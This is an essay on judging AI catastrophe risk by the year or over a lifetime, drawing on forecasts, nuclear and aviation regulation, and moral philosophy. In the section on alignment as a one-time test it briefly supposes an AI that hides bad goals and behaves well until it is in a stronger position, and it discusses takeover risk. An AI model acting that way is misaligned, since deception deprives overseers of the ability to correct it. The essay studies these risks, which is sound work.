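Several things would make successive models share more of their risk. Developers often build a new model with much the same methods as the last one and check it with much the same tests, so a mistake in the methods or a gap in the tests would affect the whole series. Models also help to build their successors. A trustworthy model might make the next one safer, and a model with hidden flaws might pass them on.

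New training methods and new abilities add risk with each new model, because it can then fail in ways that its predecessors could not. Safety knowledge going out of date also adds risk. Gan tries a version of the scenario in which only half of what researchers learn at the start of the takeoff period is still useful at the end. Pausing for a year at the start, and using the computing power that normally improves models for safety research instead, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if all the knowledge carries over, but only to about 31% if half of it is lost.

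Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects something between the two extremes. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says he thinks current fixes, such as better grading of models' work during training, will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. On that view, neighbouring models have much in common, but this similarity ends when the stakes are highest.

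A shared flaw can also stay hidden for a long time, because a weak model may have the same flaw as a strong one but lack the ability to do much harm. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, cites the finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. If that is right, the safe record of the models released so far is weak evidence about the safety of a model that could.

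### Is alignment a test that happens only once?

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The case for treating it as a one-time test is that an AI powerful enough to take over either has acceptable goals or will cause a catastrophe fairly soon. An AI with acceptable goals has good reason to keep them, since one that wants people to flourish would not want to become one that doesn't. On this view, its goals do not change at random from day to day, so there is no reason to add more risk for each day that people live alongside it.

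The main reply is that the AI will not stay the same. It may upgrade itself or design a more capable successor, and then someone, possibly an AI, has to solve the alignment problem again. An AI can make mistakes too, though probably less obvious ones than people make. A system that behaves well almost all the time could also fail badly in a situation unlike anything in its training. That would be a state hazard, because the longer the system runs, the more likely it is to meet such a situation. And an AI with bad goals may behave well until it is in a stronger position, so a failed test may not look like one at first.

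The total risk from repeated tests depends on whether they get easier. A hundred successive upgrades with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of 63%. If the first carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many upgrades there are. Someone who believes in the one-time test can therefore accept that every successor is a new test and still hold that most of the danger comes early, provided that aligned AIs are much better than people at aligning the next generation, which nobody has yet been able to check.

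Another objection is that alignment is not the only danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes other threats that very rapid AI progress would bring, including a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence and new weapons such as drone swarms. An AI that obeys its owner does nothing to prevent such a takeover. There could also be more than one transition. Bostrom considered a future in which people first emulate human brains and later build superintelligent AI, which would be a second transition with its own risk.

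Bostrom still leans towards the view that the danger comes only once. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Hellman compared nuclear war to roulette because the risk is taken repeatedly. A patient has the operation once, although some operations have to be repeated.

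### Turning forecasts into yearly rates

Published forecasts of AI catastrophe rarely come as yearly rates, and it is tempting to convert them. A 10% risk between now and 2100 averages 0.14% a year. The arithmetic is correct, but 0.14% may not be anyone's estimate of the risk in any actual year. Three people could agree on 10% by 2100 and expect very different things:

| When the danger comes | Yearly risk while it lasts | Risk by end of 2031 | Risk by 2100 | Risk by 2200 |
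|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with no end | 0.14% | 0.7% | 10% | 22% |
| One passage, 2027–2031 | 2.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One passage in the 2060s | 1.0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Most forecasters seem to assume something like one of the last two rows. According to Axios, many AI leaders and researchers tie the danger to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. For someone who expects AGI within five years, the average rate understates the near-term risk by a factor of about fifteen. It also puts most of the danger in later decades, when they think a catastrophe will already have happened or been avoided.

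The forecasts also cover very different periods:

| Forecast | Risk | Period | If spread evenly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group (2022) | 25% | until 2100 | 0.37% |
| AI Futures Project (2026), at full speed | 75% | 18-month takeoff | 60% |
| Christiano (November 2026) | nearer 10% than 1% | next year | about 10% |
| Christiano (November 2026), at full speed | about 50% | next three years | 21% |
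| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | no date | none |

The yearly rates in the last column range from 0.37% to 60%. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but some arises because the rates cover different periods. The AI Futures Project starts counting only when AI can automate software engineering, whereas Samotsvety's average includes many decades that may be safe.

Amodei's figure has no date, so it can't be converted into a yearly risk. The same is true of most of the estimates Axios collected, which go up to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Some of these estimates are for extinction, and others are for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who gave 10 to 20%, called such numbers wild guesses. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers, published in 2025, with medians of 5 to 10%. Those are far below the AI Futures Project's 75%, which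 applies only if the takeoff happens and nobody slows it down.

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that it was lower because governments might step in. Spread evenly, a 50% risk over three years is 21% a year. If that rate continued, the total would reach 90% after a decade, but a warning about the next three years is no reason to assume that it would continue.

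Christiano also spread the risk unevenly within the three years. He saw a meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months, but thought much of the total lay further out. In the interview with Patel a few days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. If the first-year risk at full speed were 15%, the other two years would need about 23% each to bring the total to 50%.

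A better way to get a yearly figure is to multiply the chance that the transition comes in a given year by the chance that it goes wrong if it does. Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and a more than 10% chance of an AI takeover under the same conditions. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply that the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists is above 30%.

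The same method helps us interpret a year without a catastrophe. If superintelligence arrived that year and stayed under control, the worst of the danger might be over. If it didn't, all of the step hazard would still lie ahead, and the next year could well be more dangerous than the last.

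## Should a risk be judged by the year or over a lifetime?

People who agree on the risk of an AI catastrophe in each future year can still disagree about whether it is the yearly risk or a person's total risk over a lifetime that has to be acceptable. Regulators of older dangers have had to make the same choice, and they have not all chosen the same way.

### What regulators chose

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets its limits by the year. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for nearly all workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom society imposes the risk. Between those limits and 1 in a million, HSE tolerates a risk if the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Below 1 in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable.

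HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) explains where these figures come from. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. The yearly risk of being electrocuted at home was roughly 1 in a million. People face these dangers all the time, so HSE expresses them all as yearly risks to make them comparable.

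The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges risk per year of reactor operation. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that operators have to show that the risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in 1,000,000. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter.

Aviation regulators measure risk per flight hour, since passengers are in danger only during the flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American rule from 1988 under which a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this figure on a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about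 a tenth of them, or about one in ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail disastrously in about a hundred ways and divided by a hundred, so the limit applies to each way of failing rather than to the whole aircraft.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges the risk from cancer-causing chemicals over a lifetime. When it cleans up contaminated land, it generally aims for an added cancer risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million over seventy years. It assumes the risk depends on the total dose, so a high dose over a short time is as dangerous as the same total spread over a long time.

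| Limit | Unit in the rule | Per year | Over a long exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, UK | year | 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% over 40 years |
| Death of a member of the public, UK | year | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% over 80 years |
| "Broadly acceptable" risk of death, UK | year | 1 in a million | 0.008% over 80 years |
| Core damage at one reactor, US | reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% over 40 years |
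| Disastrous system failure, for someone who flies 50 hours a year | flight hour | 1 in 200,000 | 0.03% over 60 years |
| Cancer from contaminated land, US | lifetime | 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 70 million | 0.01% to 0.0001% over 70 years |

Converting the limits to the same period removes some of the disagreement. HSE's one in a million a year comes to 0.007% over seventy years, which is inside the EPA's range. The higher limits still allow a lot of risk, though few industries come near them. In 1999–2000, for example, the yearly risk of death in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, or 0.19% over a forty-year career.

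### A hundred reactors at the limit

A yearly risk limit for each reactor does not cap the total risk across all reactors and years. Suppose 100 reactors each run for 40 years with a core-damage risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the most the limit allows. That makes 4,000 reactor-years, and if the reactors fail independently, the chance of at least one core-damage accident is 1 − 0.9999^4,000, or 33%.

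Core damage does not always release much radioactivity. At the limit of one in a million for a large release, the same reactors would have a 0.4% chance of at least one such release. Under the French limit for core damage, the 33% chance of core damage would fall to 3.9%.

HSE recognised this problem. Any reactor in a programme could have the accident, so the combined risk from all of them matters most. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. If there were twenty, each would have to stay below 1 in 200,000 a year. By 1992 HSE had decided to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant instead. It still thought there must be a limit to how many reactors were tolerable, but nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and competing companies would propose new stations one at a time. These practical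 difficulties don't make the total risk any less important.

### The case for the year

Someone who decides this year whether to keep a reactor or an AI model running controls this year's risk. Next year's decision-makers will know more and can shut it down. Adding forty years of risk to this year's decision would count risk from choices nobody has made yet.

In HSE's sense, people who tolerate a risk accept it for the sake of some benefit, but they keep reviewing it and trying to reduce it. A yearly limit is therefore not permission to run at that limit for forty years.

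The benefits also arrive every year. A hundred reactors that run for forty years produce 4,000 reactor-years of electricity, and anyone who adds up the risk should add up the electricity too. If each year's supply is worth that year's risk, it is hard to see why adding up forty such years would make the total risk not worth taking.

Yearly rates also make it easier to compare activities that last for different lengths of time, such as ten years of diving and a lifetime of living next to a chemical plant, and they can be compared with ordinary death rates. According to HSE's 1992 figures, a British man of 40 had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within a year, and a man of 60 a 1 in 65 chance.

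Finally, a risk that someone has already survived should not affect what they do next. After 39 years in a dangerous job, a worker deciding whether to stay for one more faces only that year's risk, not the 3.9% for the whole career.

Most of the case for judging a risk by the year assumes that next year's decision-makers can stop. A power company that has paid for a reactor will be reluctant to close it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot take back the copies. When a decision is this hard or impossible to reverse, whoever makes it should count the risk in later years too.

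### The case for the lifetime

The same people live with the danger from year to year, even though different people may make the decision each year. At Hellman's estimate of 1% a year, the risk of nuclear war adds up to 57% over the 85 years that a child born today can expect to live. A government could truthfully tell this person every year that nuclear war was unlikely in the next twelve months, even though the person would probably live to see one. They could reasonably object to the whole 57%, because they have to live through all 85 years.

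Yearly limits often depend on an assumption about how long people will face the danger. HSE chose a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as one that workers might just about tolerate for a large part of a working life. If careers lasted 400 years, the same limit would allow a 33% chance of being killed at work, and HSE probably wouldn't have kept it.

Some dangers hardly show up when people look at one year at a time. A worker who receives low doses of radiation has almost no added risk of dying from cancer for the first ten or twenty years. The risk peaks ten to twenty years after the exposure ends, when the worker may have retired. To get a yearly figure it can compare with the risk of falling off a roof, HSE adds up the radiation risk over the worker's life and divides it by the number of years of exposure.

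A yearly standard can still be very strict. Under a criterion in a 1957 report by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, accidental nuclear explosions should cause no more expected deaths each year than natural disasters did in the United States. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman applied this criterion to full-scale nuclear war, where it allows a risk of about 0.0005% a year, or 0.04% over 85 years. He estimates that the risk is 2,000 times higher. A risk that large fails a yearly standard as well as a lifetime one, so the choice of period matters only for smaller risks.

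Judging risk over a longer period does not always favour caution. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that the whole series of choices should guide each choice within it, and that over a long series nearly everyone would want to take the option with the highest expected value every time. Good and bad luck tend to even out over many small gambles, but they cannot if one of the gambles ends the series.

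### What could each person object to?

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add small ones together. In their view, a doctor could not justify leaving one patient to die in order to cure any number of headaches.

The *ex ante* and *ex post* views differ on what a person can complain about when an action is risky. On the *ex ante* view, people can complain about the chance of harm they face beforehand, so a 1% chance of death gives a complaint one-hundredth as strong as certain death does. On the *ex post* view, whoever ends up dying has a complaint about death itself, however small the chance was.

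Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with the example of a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one leg permanently paralysed. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die. The ex post view favours the first vaccine, because it is practically certain that some children would die under the second. Frick favours the second, because anyone who cared only about one child would choose it for that child, and this is true of every child.

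If a job carries a 0.1% yearly risk of death, one person could do it for forty years, or forty people could do it for a year each. HSE's limit treats these alike, and the chance that somebody dies is about 3.9% either way. On the ex ante view, the single worker has a complaint nearly forty times as strong as any of the forty would have. The ex post view gives no reason to share out the risk, because someone who dies has the same complaint in both cases. Ex ante contractualism therefore supports adding up risk over a person's life, but not over a series of different people.

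Frick adds that each step of a plan must be justifiable to everyone when the time comes to take it, even if the plan gave everyone good prospects at the start. So if the risk taken in a given year could not be justified to everyone, an acceptable total risk over a lifetime would not excuse it.

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, shows how tiny risks can add up even when each falls on a different person. Someone has swallowed poison, and you can bring one of two antidotes. One will certainly save them but leave them with a headache. The other also cures the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, in which case they die. It seems fine to bring the second, and if so, it seems fine to do the same for each person after that. After a billion people there is a 63% chance that at least one has died, and after ten billion it is practically certain. By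 accepting each tiny risk, you have in effect sacrificed several lives to cure billions of headaches, which most people think is wrong.

Derek Parfit would probably have rejected the step from one case to many, because he thought people should not ignore a tiny risk that they will take a very large number of times. Dougherty does not decide which belief to give up. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, describes much the same conflict and is reluctant to give up the idea that people may keep taking such risks.

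In Dougherty's example, each person's own risk stays at one in a billion however often the choice is repeated. A risk of human extinction, however, falls on everyone alive each time. Ten years at 1% a year give each person a 9.6% chance of dying in the catastrophe, so even on the ex ante view, each person's complaint grows stronger with every repetition. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what that person gains over those years and on the alternatives. Contractualism gives a reason to add up the risk for each person, but it does not supply a numerical limit.

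The ex ante view also has serious problems. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, leaving each of those hostages with a minor permanent disfigurement. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. On a scale where full health is 10, disfigurement 9.5 and death 0, shooting at the weak box gives every hostage an expected value of 9.62, against 9.52 for shooting at the strong ones. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let the person in the weak box die, only because nobody knows who it is. Rüger thinks this amounts to the kind of adding up across people that contractualists wanted to avoid.

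One reply, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to discount complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk estimated from what people know. The hostage in the weak box then has a complaint against certain death whether or not anyone can see inside. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another objection, that the ex ante view cannot explain why people harmed by useful but risky practices deserve compensation.

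The ex ante view also has trouble when very large numbers of people are at risk. Frick considers a trapped miner, Jones, and 100 other miners. The money needed to rescue Jones could instead be spent on safety work that would cut each of the others' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average, but none of the hundred has a claim as strong as Jones's, so Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average. Frick admits that the ex ante view goes too far at some such point, and that concern for the total loss of life has to come from outside contractualism. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could patch their theory in the same way.

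Each person's lifetime risk shows what that person could object to, but it leaves out how many people face the same risk. This omission matters a great deal for a global catastrophe. In a world of eight billion, cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save about eight million lives on average. Yet on a pure ex ante view, each of the eight billion people has a claim only a thousandth as strong as that of one person who will otherwise certainly die.

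### Are the two standards just different units?

A lifetime limit can be rewritten as a yearly one. If the danger is constant and lasts exactly eighty years, a limit of 1% over that time is the same as 0.0126% a year, or about 1 in 8,000, and it makes no difference which figure a regulator uses. Any remaining disagreement is then about how much risk is acceptable rather than about the period.

The yearly and lifetime limits can allow different amounts of risk when nobody knows how long the danger will last. If a technology is used for only ten years, the yearly limit would allow a total risk of 0.13%. The lifetime limit would allow the full 1% over those ten years, or about 0.1% a year, which is about eight times the yearly limit. It would even allow all of it in a single week. HSE rejects this kind of averaging for ordinary precautions, so a dangerous machine needs its guard even if someone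 uses it only briefly.

Judging a risk by the year and judging it over a lifetime can also give different answers if the benefits don't recur. Suppose a developer publishes an AI model that helps scientists design an important vaccine within a year, and that copies of the model then remain in use for decades, with a 0.01% yearly risk of catastrophe and little further benefit. The vaccine may easily seem worth the first year's risk of 0.01%, but over eighty years the risk is 0.8%. Someone reviewing the risk each year would find in the second year that the model was no longer worth it, but by then nobody could withdraw the copies.

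A third difference appears when the danger falls on different people in different years. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, suggested limiting the average risk to workers at a plant to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a regulatory standard because the average depends on who counts as a worker, including whether temporary staff do. Limits on each worker's lifetime risk have a similar weakness. A company can meet them by hiring more people for less time, which reduces the risk to each worker without preventing any deaths.

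The same thing happens over long periods even if nobody plans it. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, no one who lives eighty years faces more than about an 8% risk, but the risk over a thousand years is 63%. If we judge the risk only over individual lifetimes, a danger that lasts ten centuries is as acceptable as one that lasts a single century.

### How people respond to each figure

Experiments on flooding, like the seat-belt experiment by Slovic and colleagues, suggest that people take a risk more seriously when it is stated over a longer period. In 2006 Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher reported that people who read the chance of a flood over thirty years perceived more danger than people who read the chance for one year.

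In six experiments published in 2020, Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther had people make insurance decisions with real money at stake, whereas the seat-belt volunteers had only predicted their behaviour. People were more willing to protect themselves when they saw the chance of a loss over a longer period. This effect lasted even when they decided repeatedly and saw what happened each time, although a run of years without a flood might have taught them to ignore the figure. But the longer periods also made people less sensitive to the size of the probability.

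One explanation is that many people cannot work out a cumulative risk. In a 2019 study, Cristóbal De La Maza and colleagues asked people to judge the chance of at least one flood over many years. One group severely underestimated the risk, and the other moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it made riskier insurance decisions. Giving people the cumulative figure improved both their estimates and their choices.

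These experiments are a good reason to tell people the cumulative risk, since many will not calculate it correctly from a yearly one. But they can't show which period to use when judging whether the risk is acceptable. In the seat-belt study, the lifetime figures included the danger of 40,000 trips but not the effort of fastening a belt 40,000 times, which would take about 56 hours at five seconds each. A driver gets the same protection per second of effort over one trip as over a lifetime, so a belt worth wearing for fifty years is also worth wearing on an average trip. People who change their minds when the period changes are probably treating one chance in 3.5 million as zero.

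Someone who fully understands the yearly and lifetime figures could still prefer a yearly limit because they expect to be able to stop taking the risk when they learn more, or insist on a lifetime limit because they doubt that anyone will stop.

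## Can a limit on each period be applied consistently?

Someone who prefers a yearly limit still has to explain why a year is the right period. Suppose a regulator allows a chance of catastrophe of no more than 1 in 10,000 "per period" but does not say how long a period is. If a system carries a 1% risk a year, the risk from running it for a year is 100 times the limit, and the risk from running it for a month or a week is also over the limit. But the risk on any one day is only about 1 in 36,000, so the system could run every day of the year under a daily limit, even though a yearly limit would prohibit it.

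In this example, any period shorter than about three and a half days would meet the limit. A stricter limit would only require shorter periods. If the limit were 1 in a million, a period of fifty minutes would meet it.

Scaling the limit to the length of the period, so that 1 in 10,000 a year becomes about 1 in 3.65 million a day, prevents anyone from evading it by dividing time into shorter periods. But this limits only the rate of risk, not the total. Ten thousand years at 1 in 10,000 a year carry a 63% risk. Scaling by time also fails when the danger comes from each step rather than from the passage of time. A developer that must keep the risk from each new model below 1% could comply by splitting an upgrade with a 4.4% risk into five smaller ones at 0.9% each.

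Three beliefs conflict: that the same limit applies to part of a period and to the whole period, that the risk over a whole period is acceptable if the risk in every part of it is, and that some total risks are too high. Anyone who wants to be consistent has to give up at least one.

### Two skiers and one rifle

Philosophers face a version of this problem in debates about absolute moral rules. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, however much good it would do. People are rarely certain who is innocent, so the rule would forbid almost nothing if it covered only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person. But if it covered any act with the slightest chance of doing so, it would rule out almost everything people do. A natural compromise is to apply the rule only when the chance is above a threshold, say 10%.

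Jackson and Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that the compromise fails. Tarsney sets out their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018). Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Under your moral theory, you should kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but never kill someone who endangers others unintentionally, and you can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

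Suppose each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. With a 10% threshold, you should shoot each skier if they are judged separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so you must not shoot both.

If you could hit both skiers with one bullet, that would seem to be a single act with a 17% chance of killing an innocent person, which the threshold forbids. It would be odd if using two bullets instead made shooting them permissible.

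The threshold violates a principle that Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and may do the other whether or not you do the first, then you may do both. The "whether or not" matters when one act changes what the other will do. For example, a bomb disposal expert might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. The skiers are different because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

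Patrick Hawley also defended the threshold view in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, one of two replies to Jackson and Smith published together in The Journal of Philosophy (2008). A defender can accept that two permissible acts sometimes make an impermissible pair, but must then say whether you may still shoot the second skier after the first shot. If you may, a series of permitted steps can add up to something forbidden, and the ban on the pair never stops anyone. If you may not, what you may do to the second skier depends on a risk you have already taken with somebody else.

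Tarsney gives up the ban on the pair. On his view, absolute rules apply to one choice at a time, so nobody needs to compare the combined risk of several choices with the threshold. If you can shoot the skiers separately, you may therefore shoot both, with one bullet or two, because either way you are making two choices. But if the only shot available would hit both, you face one choice with a 17% risk, and you must let twenty people die. Whether you may hit both with one bullet then depends on whether you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, though he thinks any other way of saving absolute rules has drawbacks at least as serious.

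Tarsney's view, applied to time, would let a developer run a model for a year if the developer could stop on any day, but not if it had to commit to the whole year at once. This distinction makes some sense when people can learn something from one day to the next, but much less if they will have the same information every day.

### Are some risks small enough to ignore?

Many people think that a risk below some level, which risk analysts call the de minimis level, is too small to bother with. Setting such a level goes further than setting a limit on tolerable risk, because it leaves the smaller risks out of the decision altogether. Someone who tolerates a risk has still considered it and found it worth taking.

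Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no such level can work. They say it can't be one fixed number because how much a probability matters depends on how many people face it. In a world of 10^20 people, a lifetime risk of one in a trillion would mean about a hundred million deaths, yet the philosopher Martin Peterson thought nobody would doubt that such a risk is negligible.

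So the level has to depend on the context, and somebody has to choose that context. Suppose a chemical has a one in a million chance of killing each person exposed to it. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance of at least one death is 0.1%, and the town council might reasonably ignore it. If ten thousand such councils do the same, about ten people will die. The chance that nobody dies is around 1 in 22,000, so together the councils have ignored deaths that were almost certain.

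The alternative is to apply the level to the whole population over all the time that the chemical will be in use. But a regulator would then need to know how long people will use it and which other chemicals will follow. A de minimis level was appealing because it saved people from having to work out everything, and applying it this way removes that advantage. The same problem arises when a danger continues over time, because the risk can be divided among days just as it can be divided among towns. It is easy to ignore each day's risk, but a regulator has to estimate the total to find out whether ignoring it is acceptable.

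Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection, which applies only if people ignore small risks completely. Two playground paints might be alike except that one could, very rarely, give cancer to a child with an unusual condition. If that risk is below the de minimis level, the paints count as equally good, although one is plainly better. For the same reason, a developer who ignored every risk below 1 in 10,000 would see no point in a free safety measure that removed such a risk.

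A risk can also be divided by cause instead of by time. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore improbable possibilities will act differently depending on how they describe the world. A 1 in 5,000 chance of an AI catastrophe is above a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, but if people describe it as four separate routes to catastrophe, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, every route falls below the cut-off. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by first setting a total figure for all disastrous system failures and then dividing it up.

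Aven and Seif argued that the de minimis principle is still useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). The philosopher Martin Smith defended a version of the principle that ignores sufficiently abnormal events instead of sufficiently improbable ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson give three arguments against this version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023).

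Smith's idea avoids the division problem because abnormality doesn't build up over time as probability does. If it would be abnormal for a safety system to fail today, it would be just as abnormal for it to fail on some day this century. But this also makes the idea a poor guide to lasting dangers, since a century of exposure would count as no more worrying than an afternoon.

### Does anyone have a complaint about the pair?

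Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold. They argue that if the rule against killing exists because of what each person is entitled to object to, then each skier can object to a 9% chance of being killed while innocent, but nobody faces the combined 17% chance. The skiers are separate people, so nobody has a complaint about the pair of shots beyond the complaints about each shot.

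Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, replies with an example about a virus. City officials tell you that if you drive to the shop for running shoes, your car will release a virus that travels around the world until it finds and kills the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, less than a passenger's risk on an ordinary drive. But somebody is practically certain to die, so you obviously should not go.

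As a counterexample, Huemer describes a soldier in a just war who can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, the soldier may bomb the building or destroy the city, but may not shoot the brother.

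Even without these objections, the reply would not help much with the risk of extinction. As Huemer notes, the problem returns if the same person faces both risks, and everyone alive faces a risk of extinction every year.

### Judging the plan instead of the act

Another approach is to apply the limit to the whole plan. Tenenbaum starts with a case in which this is clearly right. It would be wrong to fire a six-chamber gun loaded with four bullets at Mary, which would have a 67% chance of hitting her. It would also be wrong to fire six of these guns at her with one bullet in each, which would have a 66.5% chance. Nobody would think it better to fire 220 guns that each have 200 chambers and one bullet, which would have a 66.8% chance.

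Other cases are less obvious. Tenenbaum imagines someone who takes a dog to work at a large company where one unidentified colleague has a serious allergy. The dog could harm that colleague only if the two got stuck in a lift together, so the occasional ride seems fine. Then the dog's owner becomes the lift operator and takes the dog up and down all day. Each ride is as risky as before, but if the lift gets stuck with the colleague inside, the owner can no longer call it a tragic coincidence.

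Tenenbaum concludes that bringing the dog every day is a separate act from any single ride, and may be wrong even though no single ride is. Someone who knows they will keep doing it can't choose to judge only today's ride. He thinks the same is true of ordinary prudence. It can be sensible to cycle through careless traffic to one concert but refuse to cycle the same route to work for ten years. That refusal still allows an occasional exception.

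This is much closer to how people think about repeated risks, and it explains what is wrong with approving a year one day at a time. Someone who intends to run a system all year is carrying out a plan with a 1% risk, even if they approve each day separately.

It is hard to decide what belongs to the plan. Tenenbaum says that some large undertakings, such as a criminal justice system, differ in kind from a single act with the same total risk, so a limit on single acts doesn't automatically apply to them. Huemer shows that if it did, courts would eventually have to stop convicting people. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 10%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.01%. After about 1,050 convictions at that level, the chance that at least one person was innocent passes 10%.

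Huemer also asks whose acts count towards the limit. If a jury has to include the risks that every earlier jury took, the standard of proof will rise towards certainty over time. If it includes only the risks it took itself, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure before convicting again, while a new jury could convict at 95%.

Huemer's courtroom example is a poor model for extinction in one respect. A country that holds millions of trials will convict some innocent people, so it makes sense to limit how many are convicted rather than the chance of convicting at least one. With extinction, what matters is the chance that it happens at all, so a cap on that chance over a whole programme is not absurd. Huemer's question about whose acts count is harder to avoid, because several developers can each stay within a limit while their combined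 risk exceeds it.

### Weighing the loss instead

Huemer himself proposes dropping the threshold. If a catastrophe that was sure to happen would give you a reason against acting, then a 1% chance of it gives you a reason a hundredth as strong, which you weigh against the benefits. Even a very small risk then counts against acting, and even a large one could in principle be justified.

This nearly removes the division problem. At 1% a year, the twelve monthly risks sum to 1.005%, and so do the 365 daily risks. The extra 0.005 percentage points disappear if each day's risk is multiplied by the chance of reaching that day without a catastrophe. When the benefits and the risk are both spread evenly over the year, a day of operation is worth its risk if and only if the whole year is.

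The drawback is that no level of risk is tolerable in itself. Even HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million a year, applied to a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, amounts to 8,000 deaths a year on average, before counting future generations, and whether that is worth it depends entirely on the benefits. A regulator would have to estimate those benefits and put a value on human survival, and people adopt limits to avoid arguing about either.

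This method also sets no limit on the total risk. If the benefits of each year outweigh a 1% risk of catastrophe, following it would mean carrying on for a century, with a 63% chance of catastrophe over that time.

### When the series looks better than its parts

So far the series has looked worse than the individual acts in it, but a series can also look better. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused because losing $100 would hurt him more than winning $200 would please him, but said he would happily take a hundred such bets.

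A hundred bets would win Samuelson's colleague $5,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing anything overall. But Samuelson argued that the colleague was inconsistent. If he would refuse a single bet no matter how much he had already won or lost, then after ninety-nine bets he would skip the last one if he could. So he should prefer ninety-nine bets to a hundred, and by the same reasoning ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none.

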